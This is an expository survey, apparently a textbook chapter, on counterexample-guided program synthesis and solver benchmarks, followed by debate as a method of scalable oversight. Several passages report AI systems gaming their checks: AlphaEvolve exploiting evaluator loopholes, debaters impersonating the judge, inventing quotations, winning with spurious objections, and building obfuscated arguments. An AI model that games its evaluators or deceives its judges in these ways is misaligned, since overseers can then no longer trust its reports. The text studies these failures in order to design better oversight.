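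With infinitely many candidates, the loop may never end even if a solution exists. Suppose we want a number c such that every x below 1 is at most c. If the proposer always picks the smallest c that fits the counterexamples so far, it can go from 0 to 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on without ever reaching 1. A proposer that rounds up to whole numbers finishes after one counterexample. Jha and Seshia show that always returning the smallest counterexample does not enlarge the range of programs that the loop can find, whether the proposer can store all earlier examples or only a limited amount of information.

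### More than two quantifiers

Janota and Marques-Silva, in *Abstraction-Based Algorithm for 2QBF*, applied the same idea to quantified Boolean formulas with two blocks. Janota, Klieber and colleagues, in *Solving QBF with Counterexample Guided Refinement*, went on to formulas with any number of blocks, and their solver is called RAReQS. Take a claim with three:

∃u ∀v ∃w φ(u, v, w) = 1.

A counterexample to a candidate u is now a challenge v₁ that has no response w. The next candidate must allow some response to v₁, so the solver gives that response a variable block of its own, w₁. After two counterexamples the proposer faces the question

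∃u ∃w₁ ∃w₂: φ(u, v₁, w₁) = 1 and φ(u, v₂, w₂) = 1,

which is plain satisfiability. The checker has more to do than before. To defeat u it needs a v such that every w fails, and this is again a claim with two quantifiers, so the solver calls itself on it. The weakness of the method is that the proposer's formula grows by a full copy of φ with every counterexample.

CAQE, the solver that Rabe and Tentrup present in *CAQE*, avoids the copies. It keeps one propositional formula for each quantifier block, with some extra variables that link neighbouring blocks. If φ is an AND of clauses, all that the inner blocks need to know about the outer choices is which clauses are still open. In

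∀a ∃x: (a OR x) AND (NOT a OR NOT x),

setting a = 0 satisfies the second clause and leaves the first one open, so x has to be 1. In a larger formula, thousands of different outer choices may leave the same clauses open, and one answer then covers them all.

Neither method by itself finds the general rule that x = y is a counterexample to every y in the 30-bit claim above. The solver qfun tries to learn such rules from the counterexamples found so far. Once it has guessed the rule "x = y", it can substitute y for x. The claim then becomes "y differs from y", which is false for every y, so no further search is needed. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which extend SAT solving to whole numbers, machine words and other data, can take the same shortcut. Many accept ∃∀ questions directly. They usually handle "for every x" by substituting particular values or expressions for x until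 the result is contradictory or the checker finds no more counterexamples.

CAQE can also produce the response function for a true formula, which logicians call a Skolem function. In the example it is x = NOT a. As Seidl (2024) explains in *Models and Counter-Models of Quantified Boolean Formulas*, replacing every "there is" variable by its function leaves a formula that must be true on every assignment, which a SAT solver can test. For a false formula, CAQE produces a function for the challenges. Both kinds of function may be exponentially long.

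In a dependency QBF, or DQBF, each "there is" variable has a list of the challenges its value may depend on. The claim "for every a and b there is a y that differs from a" is true if y can depend on both, but false if y can depend only on b. DQBFs suit the design of hardware in which each part receives only some of the signals. Deciding whether a DQBF is true is complete for NEXP, which is believed to be larger than PSPACE.

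### What the solvers achieve

Competitions show what these methods can solve. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports results for plain satisfiability. SMT-COMP (2025) has a track for quantifier-free formulas about machine words, and its *BV (Single Query Track)* (2025) covers quantified ones. *The QBF Gallery 2026* (Peyrer and Pulina, 2026) gives the latest results for QBF and DQBF.

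| Type of formula | Winner | Solved | Time limit per formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, 2025 | AE-Kissat-MAB | 327 of 400 (82%) | 5,000 s |
| Machine words, no quantifiers, 2025 | Bitwuzla-MachBV | 10,523 of 10,703 (98%) | 1,200 s |
| Machine words with quantifiers, 2025 | cvc5 | 952 of 1,040 (92%) | 1,200 s |
| QBF, AND of clauses, 2026 | CAQE with the preprocessor Bloqqer | 154 of 306 (50%) | 900 s |
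| QBF, other circuits, 2026 | cqesto | 222 of 376 (59%) | 900 s |
| DQBF, 2026 | P3 | 169 of 320 (53%) | 900 s |

RAReQS solved 72 of the 306 formulas in the first QBF track. P3 is a CEGIS solver, which proposes response functions and repairs them when the checker finds a challenge they fail on.

The percentages don't cleanly measure how much difficulty a quantifier adds, because the time limits differ and the organisers of the Gallery removed every new formula that all solvers could handle in a trial run. Peyrer and Pulina also found no strong correlation between a formula's hardness and its size or number of alternations. For example, one family of formulas encodes whether a player can force a win in various games. These formulas have between 10 and 72 alternations, and solvers settled 59 of the 68 selected. Another family compares configurations of products such as bicycles and the Linux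 kernel. Its formulas have a single alternation but about 10,000 "for every" variables each, and solvers left 9 of the 16 unsolved.

The entries closest to program synthesis encode whether a controller with at most k states can meet a specification of its behaviour over time. In the trial run, with 300 seconds per solver, solvers settled 80 of the 115 submitted formulas of this kind, 41 as yes and 39 as no. Another set of 334 formulas encodes the search for a system that meets a given specification. Solvers found 311 of these true and left 23 unsolved.

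Solvers reach their limits early on small formulas built to be hard. One family of formulas encodes whether numbers can be chosen from one list so that no choice of numbers from a second list brings the total to t. The lists grow with a parameter n. RAReQS and plain CAQE stopped at n = 10, and the best solver stopped at n = 30.

Extra hardware does not help much, at least for SAT. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report from a research group in Karlsruhe, gives the winning results in this year's contest as 276 formulas solved on one core in 5,000 seconds, 300 on 32 cores in 1,000 seconds, and 301 on 800 cores in 200 seconds. The 800-core winner had 32 times as much computing time as the single-core winner. The subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT appeared after the contest, but it would have made no difference for formulas of these sizes.

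### A controller for a cart

CEGIS also works when the inputs are real numbers, which the checker cannot list. Suppose a cart is at distance x from its target and moves with velocity v, and the controller accelerates it by −x − v, where −x pulls it back towards the target and −v brakes it. We want to prove that the cart always comes to rest at the target. Simulation is not enough, because there are infinitely many starting points.

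A Lyapunov function provides the proof. It gives each state (x, v) a number V that is 0 at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling until the cart is at rest there. The claim is that there is a function V such that, for every state other than the target, V is positive and falling. To keep the search small, let V have the form x² + bxv + v² with an unknown number b. From the cart's equations, V then changes at the rate

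−bx² − bxv − (2 − b)v².

The loop could run like this:

1. The proposer tries b = 0. At x = 1, v = 0 the rate is 0, so V is not falling. In general the rate there is −b, so b has to be positive.
2. The proposer tries b = 2. At x = 1, v = −1 the value of V is 0, though it should be positive. In general V is 2 − b there, so b has to be below 2.
3. The proposer tries b = 1. Now V = (x + v/2)² + ¾v², which is positive except at the target, and the rate is exactly −V. No counterexample exists.

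The last step uses algebra to cover all states at once. Random testing would have missed the problem with b = 0 in the first step, because the rate is then −2v², which is negative unless v = 0. A million random states would almost certainly include none with v exactly 0.

A barrier certificate proves safety in a similar way. It is a function B that is at most 0 at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and that never increases as the system moves. Suppose there is a wall at x = 1.2 and the cart starts somewhere with V ≤ 1. Since V is at least ¾x², which is 1.08 at the wall, B = V − 1 is a barrier certificate, and the cart never touches the wall.

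For more complicated systems, engineers represent V with a neural network and train it on the recorded states. Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao did this in 2019 and learned the controller at the same time. Their checker was dReal, a solver for real arithmetic that works with a small numerical tolerance. If dReal finds no violation, none exists, but a violation it reports may be an artefact of the tolerance. They also had to leave out a small region around the target, where V and its rate of change are so close to 0 that the solver cannot determine their signs. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can also serve as checkers. The main obstacle is the number of variables. A grid with 1,000 values per variable has a million points for the cart, but 10³⁶ for a system with twelve variables.

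### Language models as proposers

A SAT-based proposer can only search a space that somebody has defined in advance, such as pairs of constants or numbers b. A language model can propose whole programs, proofs or formulas, but without two guarantees that a SAT-based proposer provides. Its next proposal may fail on an input already in the record, and its failure to find a solution is no evidence that none exists. The first problem is easy to fix, because rerunning the recorded inputs takes little time and saves a call to the slower checker. Because of the second, the loop can confirm the claim that a solution exists but cannot refute it.

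Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to rewrite a program and an automatic evaluator to score each version. It found a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the method known since 1969 needs 49. The method has to work for every pair of matrices, but this can be checked by comparing 4,096 coefficients, because its output and the true product are both polynomials in the matrix entries.

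For ordinary software the checker is a program verifier, and the model has to supply the argument along with the code, for example a condition that stays true each time a loop repeats. Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues tested this in September 2025 on 12,504 formal specifications in three languages. The models of the time succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The sets of tasks differ, and so does the amount of proof the model has to write. Dafny and Verus pass most of the proof to an SMT solver, while in Lean the model has to write out much more of it.

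Language models can also analyse the formulas given to a solver. According to SAtRes, Johannes Fichte and colleagues presented AI agents at a workshop in July 2026 that take a plain list of clauses and reconstruct the problem it encodes. A solver can check the reconstructed problem by testing whether it leads to an equivalent formula.

### What a passed check is worth

If the final check covers every input, it does not matter where the program came from. A language model that is wrong 99 times out of 100 is as good a source as an expert, apart from the extra time that failed attempts take. We only have to trust the checker and the specification.

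The checker covers only the inputs it was given. The solution (1, 3) is right for every x from 0 to 7, but at x = −1 it gives 2, which is less than 3. If the checker had tried only the values from 0 to 3, it would have accepted (0, 3), which fails from 4 upwards. Sketch likewise guarantees correct behaviour only for inputs up to a bound that the user sets.

Solvers also contain bugs. In the trial run for the QBF Gallery, 13 solver configurations reported that a certain Connect Four formula was true and six reported that it was false. A certificate proved that it was true, and the organisers disqualified the six. The four configurations that solved the most formulas in that track, up to 166, were all disqualified, three because of this formula and one because of another. Their developers traced the problem to one build of a preprocessing program.

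The last round of CEGIS is the risky one in this respect, because it ends with a solver's report that no failing input exists. The SAT Competition accepts such an "unsatisfiable" answer only if a separate program has checked a proof of it. This program is allowed 45,000 seconds, nine times as long as the solver. In 2026, SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* required certificates for both "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" answers. However, SAtRes entered a version of its parallel solver that checks its proofs as it runs, and it did much worse than the version that doesn't.

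An imperfect checker is more dangerous inside a loop than outside one. Suppose a checker misses the error in one wrong program out of 1,000. That may be acceptable for a single program, but if the proposer submits 1,000 wrong programs, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%, and the loop stops at the first one that does. The chance can be higher if the proposer learns from its scores. When Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in 2025, it sometimes exploited loopholes in the evaluator. If a function had to be positive everywhere and the evaluator tested only a grid of points, the system could find functions that were positive on the grid and negative in between. Interval arithmetic prevents this because it bounds the function everywhere between two grid points.

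A wrong program can pass the checker if the specification leaves out a requirement. Without the lower bound max(x, 3), the example's first candidate, (0, 0), would have passed. Similarly, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies "the output is in increasing order", even if we add "every item in the output occurs in the input". A specification for sorting must also require the output to contain each item exactly as often as the input does. Sketch lets programmers supply a reference version of the program instead of writing out such requirements. The new program must then agree with the reference on every input within the bound, including any on which the reference is wrong.

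## Two AI debaters and a limited judge

Program synthesis needs a fast test, but nobody can write one for whether a plan is wise or a long report is honest, so a person has to judge. People can often recognise a good answer they could not have found themselves, but they may miss a subtle flaw. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that a second AI system point out flaws while the first defends its answer.

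In debate, two AI systems state their answers to a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards each system only for winning. Debate is a training method, so users of the finished system can take its opening answer. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, honesty is the best strategy and training should lead to it.

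### One more turn, one more quantifier

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, are debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. The judge learns little from this, because there may be a better place. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Each statement can change who seems to be right, and each corresponds to a quantifier. Alice is claiming that there is a destination such that, for every alternative, there is an objection that survives every reply.

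Irving and colleagues connect the game to complexity classes by replacing the judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H that reads the question q and the statements.

| Statements | Claim that Alice has to defend | Class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) = 1 | P | learning from labelled examples |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) = 1 | NP | one system learns from rewards |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂ | a game with two moves |
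| k | k alternating quantifiers | Σₖ | a game with k moves |
| polynomially many | as many quantifiers as moves | PSPACE | a game of variable length |

If the debate consists of one statement, the judge checks it as a certificate. If the debaters can make polynomially many statements, then for every problem in PSPACE there is a judge such that the correct side wins when both play optimally. This follows because QBF with no limit on quantifier alternations is PSPACE-complete, and the debaters can take turns setting its variables.

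Interactive proofs also cover PSPACE, but their verifier needs a formula to turn into a polynomial, and we have no such formula for a person's judgement. Debaters only need the judge's verdicts, so the debate theorem still holds if H is a black box.

### Counting primes by halves

Irving and colleagues describe a debate about the number of primes in a range. Suppose Alice says there are 12 primes below 32, when there are 11. In each round, Alice has to split the range in her latest claim into two halves and give a count for each that adds up to her total, and Bob picks the half to dispute.

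| Alice's claim | Alice's split | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 primes from 0 to 31 | 6 up to 15, 6 from 16 | 6 and 5 | 16 to 31 |
| 6 primes from 16 to 31 | 3 up to 23, 3 from 24 | 3 and 2 | 24 to 31 |
| 3 primes from 24 to 31 | 1 up to 27, 2 from 28 | 0 and 2 | 24 to 27 |
| 1 prime from 24 to 27 | 0 up to 25, 1 from 26 | 0 and 0 | 26 and 27 |
| 1 prime among 26 and 27 | 26 is not prime, 27 is | neither is prime | 27 |

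The judge finds that 27 = 3 × 9, and Bob wins. This took five additions and a test of one number. For all numbers of up to 100 bits, of which there are about 10³⁰, it would take 100 additions and one test.

The judge never had to confirm that there are six primes up to 15. As in the midpoint game for memory-bounded computations, a false claim always has at least one false half, which Bob can pick. If the total is true, Alice can defend it by giving the true counts. The one branch the judge sees can stand for the whole tree because the opponent could have steered the debate into any other. Similarly, an amateur can tell who won a game of Go by counting the score, even if they can't assess the moves.

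### What has to be true for the theorem to apply

Both debaters have to play optimally. If Bob had disputed the numbers up to 15 in the first round, Alice would have won with a false total, because that half was right. A transcript therefore supports the answer only if we have reason to believe that the losing side could not have played better, so it is not a certificate.

The judge also has to be right about the last step and follow rules that may feel unnatural. Bob needs to refute only one of Alice's arguments, even if she has given several, whereas a speaker in a competitive debate between people loses points for leaving an argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge moved by one point may keep believing it after the opponent has shown that another was misleading.

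Finally, the dispute must end in something the judge can check. Two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Other questions could be settled by something the judge can check, but only after more turns than the debate allows. A debater should be able to win by arguing that a question is of this kind, and the opponent can refute this by settling the question in time. If such arguments succeed too easily, though, the best strategy is always to claim that the question can't be settled, and debate becomes useless.

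### How little the judge has to read

Long before anyone proposed debate for AI safety, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues asked how a voter who hears only a few sound bites could tell which candidate won a debate. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995), they proved that a verifier who tosses O(log n) coins and reads a constant number of bits of the debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

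The two players debate whether a quantified Boolean formula (QBF) is true. In each round, a player writes down a tree with its replies to all the challenges so far. The verifier compares the two players' final trees, which share one line of play. If that line is complete, the verifier evaluates the formula on it. If it is incomplete, a player has stalled, so the verifier picks an earlier round at random and checks whether both players kept their previous replies unchanged and whether the player defending the formula answered the latest challenge.

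A line through n variables can grow in at most n − 1 rounds without becoming complete, so stalling shows in almost every round of a much longer debate. With g rounds, the defender of a false formula escapes detection with probability at most 2(n − 1)/(g − 3), or 9.9% for 100 variables and 2,003 rounds. An error-correcting code then spreads the information in each move over many bits, so the verifier can sample a few bits instead of reading whole rounds.

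The coins are essential, because without them a verifier who reads a constant number of whole rounds decides exactly the problems in the polynomial hierarchy, and one who reads a constant number of bits decides only those in P. Drucker later shortened the transcripts in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*. If circuits of size s describe the original debate, the new debate has total length s, up to powers of log s.

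In *Making Games Short* (Feige and Kilian, 1997), the judge can question each debater in private. One question to each, with one answer, is then enough for PSPACE. This single exchange can replace a long public debate because neither debater can adapt to what the other has said. Polynomially many rounds of private questions reach EXP. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) listed as open the cases in between, where the number of turns is fixed and at least three.

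In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) returned to public debates and counted every bit that a deterministic judge reads from the question or the transcript. They proved that debates in which the judge reads O(log n) bits can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. An algorithm can solve these problems in polynomial memory given a polynomial-length advice string for each input length.

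A new version of debate has the debaters do the judge's work as well. An ordinary debate ends with the judge running a fast computation, which a circuit of m gates can carry out. In the new version, Alice writes down a value for every gate, and Bob names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, value and two inputs, a total of log₂ m + 3 bits, or 13 bits for a circuit of 1,024 gates. If Alice's final output is wrong, at least one gate must contain an error, so Bob can always name one.

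For the converse, suppose a judge reads at most ℓ bits and may choose each position based on the bits already read. Across all possible runs, the judge can reach fewer than 2^ℓ positions. If ℓ is a constant multiple of log n, this number is polynomial, so the debaters can leave out the rest of the transcript, and a table of the judge's rules fits into the advice string. The same count shows that if the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, because all n positions must be reachable.

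For a question of a million bits, the judge has to read at least about 20 bits, and the protocol comes close to that minimum only if the judge's circuit has about as many gates as the question has bits. If the number of gates is the square of the number of bits, the judge reads 43 bits and Alice has to write down a trillion gate values. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that about 20 bits are enough however complex the problem, but this holds only for the smaller circuits. The constant number of bits in the 1995 theorem doesn't conflict with the lower bound, because Condon and colleagues don't count the bits of the question that the verifier reads.

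### From pixels to language models

In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise a handwritten digit from a few random bright pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate, two players saw the whole image, committed to different digits and took turns revealing a pixel to the judge. One player always defended the true digit. Both searched through possible continuations of the game, much as a chess program does.

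An image counted as a success only if the honest player won against all nine wrong digits. The honest player did so on 88.9% of images with six pixels revealed and 85.2% with four. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance, the figures fell to 74.4% and 59.7%. Because revealed pixels were always genuine, the experiment tested how well players select evidence, not whether a judge can detect a false argument.

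The first studies with text used questions about long stories. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of arguments written by people did not significantly help human judges. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with human debaters who could quote from a story that the judge could not see. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in the same kind of test. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% when weaker models were the judges and from 60% to 88% when people were.

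Later in 2024, a Google DeepMind team tested debate on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see everything. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, infer that part of the earlier gain, when the story was hidden from the judge, came from debaters passing on evidence rather than from better checking.

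Their own experiment used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge who saw the task and the solution decided whether it was right. They compared this with a proposer who argued without a critic. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge who approves everything does badly.

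| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

With a simpler prompt, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairings, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish this pattern as a rule.

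Further rebuttals made no measurable difference. An answer and a critique are two moves, so these results support the step from "there is" to "there is, for every", but not the steps to higher levels.

### Training with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate for its original purpose, which was to train a model. Alice solved competition-style mathematics problems, Bob criticised the solutions, and a weaker model decided whether the final answer was right. The same model learned both roles. The comparison run had no critic, so Alice only had to convince the judge.

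Without a critic, Alice learned to cheat by writing text that impersonated the judge or the absent Bob. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions did this. Alice's reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic (74.7%) than without one (72.6%), and training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

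This study also contains some evidence that a third move helps. Letting Alice answer the critique made the judge more reliable and Alice more accurate when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. It had no such effect with the standard judge.

Bob also cheated, winning almost every debate in early runs without a word limit by writing at length, and inventing quotations from Alice's solution when the judge was weakened. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. To prevent this, they limited critiques to 150 words, but the limit also makes it harder to explain a subtle mistake. In a similar study by Wells and colleagues the same year, accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

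### Human judges

People's prior beliefs are another complication. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how well people with differing beliefs judged claims about COVID-19. After a debate, they were right 70.1% of the time, while language models playing people with similar profiles were right 78.5% of the time.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite pattern in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people and used ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in three turns of at most 100 words each. The judge chose between the statements before and after reading the debate.

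| Judge | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, voting weighted by confidence | debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | debate | 85.3% | 79.0% (not significant) |
| Gemma-3-4B | debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain for individual people is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks, because those who read a debate started well below the 50% expected by chance, while the consultancy group started at about 50%. With roughly 100 people per condition, a final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly above chance. The trial is better evidence that debate can weaken false beliefs than that it reliably leads people to the truth. Letting the human judges discuss the debate with one another afterwards did not help.

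### Amplification and market making

Debate is one of several proposals for supervising systems more knowledgeable than their supervisor. In amplification, a person answers a question with the help of an AI system that answers smaller questions, and the system then learns to give the combined answer by itself. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares this division of a task with how a debate narrows to an easily checked claim. In market making, one system predicts what the person will conclude, and another earns a reward for arguments that change the prediction. Training has succeeded when no argument changes the prediction.

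Evan Hubinger compared such proposals by complexity class. He assumed a polynomial-time judge and perfect training, and asked which problems the judge could trust the answers to. His updated list appears in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*.

| Class | Proposals |
|---|---|
| P | imitating human answers |
| PSPACE | debate |
| EXP | amplification, market making, and recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems |
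| NEXP | debate with cross-examination, in which a debater can question an earlier copy of the opponent |
| R, everything that an algorithm can decide in any amount of time | amplification and market making with pointers to texts too long to read |

These are lower bounds, so a proposal may reach further than its place in the list.

Amplification reaches EXP because short questions can refer to places in an exponentially long computation. For example, "what is in memory cell j at step i?" fits on one line even when i is as large as 2¹⁰⁰. The answer follows from a few answers about step i − 1. The person checks only this connection and relies on the system for the earlier answers. If training is perfect, the answers are right at step 0, so they are right at step 1, and so on. A debate about the same computation might have to trace an error back through all 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would take too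 many turns.

However, a higher complexity class does not make a proposal safer. A single wrong answer at step 5 could spoil all the later ones, and amplification in this form has no opponent who gains by finding the error. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) doubt that any physical computer will solve the hardest instances of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. If they are right, the difference between PSPACE and EXP is little help in predicting which method would work better in practice.

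### A person is not a polynomial-time verifier

The most common criticism of debate is that the judge in the complexity results, H, is an algorithm that never makes a mistake, while a human judge's verdict can depend on wording, time pressure and prior beliefs. Irving and colleagues themselves describe these results as analogies only.

Part of the objection can be answered well, because the theorem treats H as a black box and nobody has to write human judgement down as a program. The judge only has to give the right verdict on the simple questions where debates end. A dispute about a proof of several thousand pages, for example, could narrow to one inference that a person can check without knowing the field. The result about reading O(log n) bits requires more, because Bob has to point to a gate in a circuit that everyone knows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case of judges with hidden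 inner workings as an open problem.

The judge's mistakes are harder to deal with, because debaters can look for them. If the judge in the example believed that 27 was prime, Alice would win with the false total of 12 by counting 27 as the extra prime. As with attacks on neural networks, a low error rate on random questions offers no protection.

Lechner and colleagues proved that such errors can also multiply during training. For every constant d greater than 1, they construct a problem on which the best deterministic learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge. But if k of the judge's verdicts are wrong, every learner can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees correct labels except for k false ones, the best methods make only slightly more than k mistakes when k is large.

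Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, training them, and avoiding questions that people judge badly. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they share a misconception, voting does not help. This may be one reason why, in the trial by Carro and colleagues, voting raised accuracy among people but brought no significant gain for panels made up of copies of one model.

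Irving and colleagues also argue that judges don't have to be perfect. Above some threshold of competence, they expect the debaters' ability to be the only practical limit. They leave open whether people are above that threshold. A debate follows a single line of argument, which may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Bob can then be right and still lose, because neither debater has a reason to use a turn to defend a premise they both accept.

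## Debaters with limited computing power and knowledge

The theorem that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE assumes that both debaters play perfectly. In the debate about primes, Bob always knew which half of the range to dispute, because he could count the primes in each half himself. A debater with realistic computing power may know that the opponent is wrong without knowing where the error is. A winning reply then exists, but nobody has a fast way to compute it.

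### Flaws that nobody can find

Some fast tests show that a number is not prime without revealing a factor. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Such a test takes a fraction of a second for a number with 617 digits, while RSA encryption relies on the assumption that nobody can quickly factor the numbers of this size that it uses.

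Suppose Alice claims that a 617-digit product of two large primes is itself prime. She picks a number X and splits her claim into "there is no factor below X" and "there is no factor from X up to the square root". Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that one half is false, but not which one. If he could always tell, he could keep halving the range until he found a factor. If he guesses instead, his chance of being right every time is about 2⁻¹⁰²⁴.

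Barnes and Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which few steps are flawed, and the argument is too long to find them by random search. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring example would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that finding factors is known to be hard, so his failure to point to the error proves little.

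Their experiments with human debaters worried them more. For every physics question they were studying, they could construct an obfuscated argument that they saw no way to distinguish from an honest one. To defend a false answer, the liar picks a relevant subclaim that would support it and has about an even chance of being true. The liar then defends the subclaim in the same way. If the chances are independent, ten subclaims have a 1 in 1,024 chance of all being false. So the liar almost certainly uses a true claim to support a false one somewhere in the chain, and does not need to know where.

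Judges can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest arguments are often long too. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps and the conclusion needs all of them, the judge should be only about 37% sure of the conclusion. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has to say, "One of these steps is wrong, but I can't tell which", and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument.

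Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, we can trust answers only to problems in MA, the class where yes answers have certificates that a randomised algorithm can check. MA lies within the second level of the hierarchy, so these debaters gain almost nothing from the long alternation that let debate reach PSPACE.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid hidden flaws by making every step explicit. They treat human judgement as an oracle, which the debaters try to predict and the judge can consult. For a computation of T steps, the basic protocol works like the debate about the gates of a circuit. Alice writes down every step, including her prediction of what a person would say wherever the computation requires human judgement. Bob names a wrong step, and the judge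 checks only that one, asking a person if necessary.

Bob can find an error by checking the steps one at a time. The honest debater needs only about T log T computation steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of questions to people does not grow with T. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge can be efficient.

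It also allows cross-examination of separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate, which makes it harder for a liar to keep the story consistent. This is easy to arrange with language models by deleting the earlier messages from the model's context.

People often disagree, so a second version uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study because she estimates that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes her estimate, the judge polls raters, and Alice loses if the result is too far from three quarters.

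Small errors in these estimates can add up over many steps. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, which means that if no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than Kδ. The number of samples the judge needs is then proportional to K² and does not depend on T. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge needs about 20 million samples for K = 1, so the theorem is only a proof of principle.

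The main restriction is that there must be a complete argument that is short enough to write down and whose steps people could check. If Alice has written a large program, she has to document how and why every part works. A model that has learned a reliable shortcut from its training data may give the right answer but be unable to produce such an argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately on any question.

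### Betting on subclaims

To avoid writing everything out, the debaters have to go back to splitting claims and following one branch. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, make this safer by changing Bob's task. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to estimate how likely each subclaim is. (Their protocol dates from 2025, and the 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem.) Each round goes as follows:

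1. Alice, the prover, splits the current claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. Alice picks a subclaim to pursue and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

Human judgement settles the bet in the last round. In earlier rounds, Bob's own estimates one level further down settle it, so he is penalized if his estimates contradict each other. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice can recover her earlier losses once Bob's error is exposed.

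Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob can say that each subclaim is equally likely to be the false one. Under his estimate, the main claim is certainly false, although each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks, she is betting at fair odds, so she gains nothing on average. In the older form of debate, not knowing which subclaim was false did not put her at a disadvantage.

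If an honest Alice can answer all the subclaims and her argument is stable, she has a positive expected payoff against every possible Bob. For every dishonest strategy, there is a Bob who keeps Alice's average payoff close to what her share of correct answers deserves. Bob needs more computing power than Alice by a factor that includes 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims, 2³ᵠ is about a billion.

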